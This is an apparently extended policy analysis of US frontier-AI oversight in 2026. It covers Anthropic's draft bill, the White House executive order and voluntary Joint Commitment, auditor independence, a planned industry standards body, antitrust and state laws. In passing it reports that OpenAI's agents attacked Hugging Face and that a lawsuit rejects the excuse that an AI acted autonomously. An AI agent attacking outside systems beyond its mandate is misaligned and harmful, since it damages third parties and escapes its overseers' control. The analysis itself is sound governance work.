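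In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would at least set standards for evaluators. Under the draft, the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk. A lawyer at the advocacy group Encode concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim does say the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated research.

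The June framework listed a requirement to go to court among the possible safeguards against abuse of power, so the draft's requirement is not in itself a retreat. But the framework would have let an agency sue when an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, while the draft would make the Commerce Department build a separate case. Because evaluators would also certify themselves, outside testing would lose most of its force.

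Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put the framework's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. This is the stronger argument, because a draft tends to become the starting point for negotiation, and other companies will ask for less. The best defence of the draft is that a modest bill might have had a chance where a strict one had none, since the majority in Congress had done little about AI.

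### Self-interest and sincerity

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) presents the case that Anthropic's proposals are self-interested. The company was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for slower development, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company waits the same number of weeks, the leader stays ahead. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

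On the sincere reading, Anthropic means what its founders have said since they started it, and wants rules because it cannot make the whole industry careful by itself. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that such advocacy has led to accusations of regulatory capture. We would expect Anthropic to praise regulation on either reading, so its praise is almost no evidence for one over the other. But we would expect the content of the rules to differ.

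The penalties a company supports can indicate why it wants a rule. A company that wants one mainly for appearances should prefer a small fixed fine, while one that wants its competitors to obey needs a fine large enough to change their behaviour. Anthropic's June framework passes this test because its penalties grow with revenue and repeated violations. Anthropic's support for SB 53 does not, because a $1 million fine would hardly deter a company of its size.

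Control over enforcement is a more revealing test, because a sincere company should accept a judge that it can't choose or ignore. The embedded evaluators partly meet this test. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties. Today, an evaluator who finds a danger at an AI company can publish a criticism, but the company can still release the model. The June framework would add the penalties. The October draft fails the test because it would have let the developer choose and pay an unlicensed evaluator.

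Hashim has a third explanation for that failure. He thinks the draft came from a company that wanted to protect itself after a capricious executive branch had targeted it. A developer could sincerely want its competitors regulated, accept the expense of regulation, and still fear that officials would use their power to block models as a political weapon. But if fear of abuse were the only motive, the company could have asked for an independent commission, strict rules of evidence and quick appeals, without also proposing to bar the government from setting standards for evaluators or to exclude the states.

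Timing can also separate the motives. DuPont's search for substitutes slowed when the threat of regulation receded, which suggests that the threat had been driving it. Anthropic supported the laws in California and New York while the White House was hostile to state regulation, when it could have stayed silent, as other companies did. That counts modestly in its favour, because the laws burdened it so little. In June it also urged Congress not to block state laws without a rigorous federal replacement, as the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported. The October draft is harder to reconcile with sincerity because it appeared just as the threat was growing, when a weak federal law could have forestalled a stronger one in the spring. Stronger state laws were on the way, and the Democrats, who went on to win both houses of Congress in November, had promised to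 act. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to try when they take control in January.

The most demanding test is whether a company supports a rule that would restrict its current models. Amodei's proposed speed limit at least partly meets this test, because its waiting period would immediately slow Anthropic's research. The wait would also preserve Anthropic's lead over American competitors, but not over Chinese competitors the law did not cover, so the proposal is not clearly in the company's interest.

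The June framework would let the government act if a developer skipped an evaluation, if the evaluator lacked time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It would not stop a release if a proper evaluation left that risk in doubt, as METR's October review of Anthropic did. Anthropic has not asked for a law that would keep a model off the market until its developer had resolved the doubt.

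## The United States in 2026: voluntary standards without a binding rule

No federal law requires an American company to test a frontier model, or to meet any safety standard, before releasing it. During 2026 the White House and the leading developers introduced voluntary measures instead. Companies may show new models to the government early, six have promised to hire outside auditors, and three plan to set up their own standards body.

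### From the June order to the December deadlines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order's text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American leadership in AI partly to the refusal of "overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, national security agencies use classified benchmarks to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

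The law firm WilmerHale notes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the order creates no licence, compulsory test or government veto, so a developer that takes part still chooses its release date. A separate framework covers the details of the reviews. Nolan reports that officials discussed it at the White House on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The administration did not publish it.

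Some companies wanted more than this. On the day of the order, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted a standards body under federal oversight. A draft executive order would have provided for one, but it stalled because too few people in the administration supported it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

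Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page agreement with Trump. It has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second reflects another order of the same day, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, as The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced. A federal task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December it met the six companies, which agreed to the first deadlines:

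- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These pledges are still voluntary, and auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 6 December 2026).

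### The Joint Commitment clause by clause

The agreement describes four layers of control and includes a promise to keep working on standards. The clauses below follow the account in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

| Clause | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems | Each company | The company's internal team | None |
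| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems get fixed | Each company | The outside auditor and the board | None |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody | The board committee, which receives the report | None |
| An independent board committee that oversees the rest | Each company | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices | The companies together | Nobody | None |

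Banks have similar layers of internal checks, but public supervisors examine those checks. Here the last check is a committee of the company's own board. The auditor reports to that committee, and the agreement gives neither the government nor the public a right to see the report.

Each company will write its own "minimum internal standards" by the January deadline, so the minimum can differ between companies. One might require a filter to stop 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests and another 90 per cent, and both would have kept the promise. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) observes that the companies have also not defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. These are very loose management requirements, since no regulator sets criteria for each company's plan or reads it.

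An internal team also needs the power to stop unsafe work. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the report is right, OpenAI already had staff who saw the problem, and another team with no more authority might also be ignored.

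Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which supports limited government, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves some questions open. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, written for the news site Axios, is less favourable and summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

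A company that broke a promise might still face some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as a deceptive practice, as it has done with privacy policies, and securities law punishes statements that mislead investors. In a lawsuit over an accident, a jury might also wonder why the company never had the outside audit it promised. But these laws apply only if the promise was definite enough to break. A promise to "hire an external auditor" probably is, but a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting probably isn't. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with wrongdoing, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission.

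### Who counts as an auditor

The companies had four weeks from the December meeting to hire auditors, in a field with no agreed qualifications. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the agreement for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might examine controls it helped to design, or accept a scope that leaves out the main dangers. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

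Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and such rules would favour firms that already hold accreditation. Other auditing firms with similar interests have joined the discussion. The accounting firm EY published its advice for company boards, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), on the part of its website that offers assurance services. Another commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), openly argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

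Premise 4 also applies to auditors. A thorough audit costs more and is more likely to produce bad news, so a company that can choose its auditor has two reasons to prefer a lax one. Suppose a company's system has a serious fault, and each of five audit firms has an independent 20 per cent chance of missing it. If somebody else assigns one firm at random, the company has a 20 per cent chance of a clean report. If the company can try all five and keep the best result, its chance is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67 per cent. The auditors' self-interest therefore doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to let someone else write the qualifications.

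Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The accounting profession largely supervised itself until 2002, when Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit and set up a board to inspect audit firms. The comparison has limits, because accountants in 2002 had detailed rules on what correct accounts looked like, while AI auditors have no comparable rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

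### Secret reviews and the government's own testers

A different weakness of the June framework is that outsiders cannot read it. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups asked the president to publish it. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Like the small developers, they feared that secrecy would favour the largest companies. They also said Congress needed to see the framework before writing a law.

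The letter accepts that the government may have to withhold some parts. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to which models the framework covers, how long a review lasts or who receives early access. The letter's claim that the framework includes the power to deny the public access to a model is less convincing, because the June order leaves the release decision to the developer. But an unpublished framework could not become a common standard, because companies outside the group would not know what to meet and nobody could tell whether those in the group had met it.

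The government's technical expertise on AI standards is concentrated in a small centre at the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has since been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The department has voluntary testing arrangements with several leading developers. In November, an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

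This does not show that anyone has changed a test result. A president is entitled to direct the executive branch, and a task force that negotiates with AI companies needs technical advice. The concern is that a White House that dislikes a company, or wants its cooperation, could later pressure the testers. That possibility gives other companies and the public less reason to believe the results. The damage would be greater if Congress made those results binding, since a bad result could then keep a product off the market. The usual protection is to give the agency's head a fixed term and require the agency to publish its methods. A fixed term may offer little protection, though, because the Supreme Court has become increasingly willing to let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

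### A FINRA without an SEC

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic based their planned Standards Authority on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers, but the plan lacks most of the features that give FINRA its power. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

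| | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law for most brokers | Voluntary |
| Size of the industry | More than 3,000 firms | Three founding companies |
| Public supervision | The SEC approves most rules and can rewrite them | None |
| Inspections | FINRA examines its members' books | Auditors that the Authority certifies |
| Fines | Yes, subject to review by the SEC | Not announced |
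| Expulsion | Usually ends the broker's business | Harms the company's reputation |

Membership matters most, because the other powers depend on it. A broker accepts an expensive rule because leaving FINRA would mean leaving the business, but a developer that dislikes one of the Authority's tests can resign and keep selling its models. The founders will therefore have to keep every standard at a level their least willing member will accept, unless members lose something by leaving.

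Someone other than Congress could create that cost. Insurers might charge nonmember developers more, or banks might refuse to buy from them. The federal government could require certification from its suppliers, much as it listed safety features for the cars it bought in 1965. WilmerHale expects some of the June order's voluntary provisions to become part of government purchasing. A purchasing requirement would put pressure on companies that sell to the government, but not on a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

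The small number of firms is also a weakness. No single broker pays for much of FINRA's budget, so FINRA can punish one without endangering itself. If three companies fund the Authority, each could threaten its survival by leaving. Certifying auditors would fill the gap Desai describes, but the companies being audited would then control who may audit them. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the September agreement but are not among the three founders, and neither list includes Amazon or Microsoft.

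As a private body with no government powers, the Authority would avoid the constitutional disputes that have troubled the horse-racing authority. It could also start within months and produce tests that a later law could adopt, as SAE's committees did for cars. Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg have both criticised the idea that AI companies can regulate themselves. Their objection applies more to using the Authority in place of a regulator than to using it to draft standards.

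### When rivals may agree on safety

A standards body run by competitors also has to comply with antitrust law. Agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output are normally illegal, whatever the reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Neither a shared test of whether models help people make biological weapons nor an exchange of accident reports restricts output, so both are probably lawful. A promise by every leading developer to release nothing new for 90 days looks much more like a restriction of output. An agreement to withhold any model that fails the shared test falls between these cases.

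An agreement among competitors can be illegal even if they sincerely made it for safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it thought cheap engineering would make buildings dangerous. The Supreme Court held that arguments that competition itself is harmful should be made to Congress rather than the courts. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

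Standards bodies already have some protection from antitrust suits. Under a 2004 law, a body that notifies the government of its work faces the rule of reason and ordinary damages instead of triple damages. But the law covers only bodies with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, and it does not protect the companies that take part. An authority controlled by three developers might not qualify.

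Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, are sponsoring a bill on antitrust and cooperation on AI safety. Supporters of an antitrust exemption argue that companies will avoid useful cooperation if a mistake could cost them triple damages. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but a state or a private competitor can still sue, and a later administration can reverse that position.

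The car industry's history is a strong argument against giving AI developers an antitrust exemption. In the 1950s the American carmakers agreed to work together on equipment to reduce exhaust pollution and to share their patents. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay the equipment, with none installing it before the others. The companies settled without admitting guilt. AI developers with an exemption could similarly agree that a safeguard was not ready, and so all avoid the expense of adding it.

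*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes antitrust experts on this question. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the enforcement agencies. One feared that weighing lost competition against safety would invite agencies to weigh many other social aims too. Another would allow an exemption for explicit coordination. A third argued that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, so the best policy was to regulate AI in advance.

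If Congress wants an exemption, it could model it on the Defense Production Act, which protects companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement. Officials must attend the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this law in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. A similar rule for AI would let developers agree on a pause only if a public official had approved its length and purpose.

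Companies that agree on voluntary safety standards need protection from antitrust liability. A binding rule would mostly remove that need, because companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other.

### How firms kept earlier promises

The September agreement followed earlier voluntary commitments. Seven companies made commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models inside and outside the company before release, protect them against theft, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, as Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) records.

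Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani checked these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the eight commitments into specific criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies averaged only 17 per cent on protecting their model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

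The method counts only public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have had excellent security that it did not disclose. But the public cannot tell whether a company's security was good, and a promise that nobody can check puts little pressure on the company that made it. The scores are therefore better evidence of weak accountability than of bad faith.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. Four more joined later. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline, promised to revise it within three months, and took about six. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, then graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per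 cent. A framework combining the best practices already present in the 12 would have scored 52 per cent, so each company could have raised its score substantially by adopting practices its competitors already used.

SaferAI's criteria were demanding, and it graded only documents, so its scores do not show whether companies followed their frameworks. Keeping such commitments is a separate difficulty. Google had also promised in Seoul to be open about how it managed risks, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, at first in a version it called experimental, about three weeks before publishing a safety report on the model.

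The carmakers' 2016 promise on automatic emergency braking had a better result. It set a measurable level of performance and a deadline, and outsiders published each company's progress. The December deadlines add the dates that the September agreement lacked, but the AI companies still have no set level of performance to meet. By February it should be possible to tell whether each company has hired an auditor, though it may not be possible to tell whether any model is safer as a result.

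### What state laws already require

Several states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a company must follow the safety framework it publishes and report any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, which a rule that applied only to sales would not cover.

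SB 53 can also make a voluntary promise binding. If a developer promises in its framework that an outside auditor will check its controls every year, skipping the audit breaks the law. The framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. Standards from the planned Authority could therefore have some legal effect in California before Congress acts. A company can reduce its risk of breaking the law by writing a vague framework, because SB 53 does not set the level of safety that the framework must achieve.

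New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual outside audit, so companies it covers will need auditors whether or not they keep their promise to the White House.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York caps fines at $1 million for a first violation, the same as California, and at $3 million for later ones. Suppose a precaution delays a release by two weeks and each week of delay costs the company $20 million. Skipping the precaution saves $40 million, so even if a $3 million fine were certain, it would offset less than a tenth of the savings.

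Private lawsuits may matter more. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident relies on California's law against computer fraud. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that a company cannot excuse itself by saying its AI acted autonomously.

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order sought to counter them, but a president cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override such laws, but its earlier attempts failed. Until it succeeds, American developers have several overlapping sets of binding disclosure duties and no common safety standard.

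### What Congress would have to add

Congress could copy the September agreement into a statute almost word for word. Every large developer would then need internal controls, an auditor and a board committee, including those that never signed. But each would still write its own minimum standards and choose its own auditor, so the law would enforce the existence of the arrangements and very little about their quality. An enforceable common standard needs several more things:

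1. A duty that applies to every developer above a threshold, including foreign ones that sell in the United States, whether or not they have joined anything.
2. A public agency that can approve, order, rewrite and withdraw standards. The planned Authority could supply drafts.
3. Auditors with a licence, full access to the models and records, and a duty to report serious findings to the agency as well as to the board. The agency would assign them, while a levy on developers would pay them.
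4. Penalties that grow with revenue, and a power to delay or reverse a release, with quick review by a court.
5. Publication of the rules and of each audit's scope and main findings, except for details that would help attackers or rivals.

The *FRONTIER Act* would supply part of this by letting the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for every large developer's safety framework. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but finds that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Such records would take little effort to add, and an auditor can learn more from a log of who approved a release, and on what evidence, than from an explanation written after something went wrong.

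Congress would also have to decide what happens to state laws. Companies want a single rule, but if the federal standard replaces state law, the public depends entirely on Congress to keep that standard up to date. As a compromise, federal law could replace state laws only on subjects where the agency has an approved standard in force. States could then continue to regulate a danger such as loss of control until the agency had a working test for it. This would also give companies a reason to help finish the federal standards.

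*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, and Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a binding standard would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, unless Trump changes his mind or signs a bill as part of a larger bargain.
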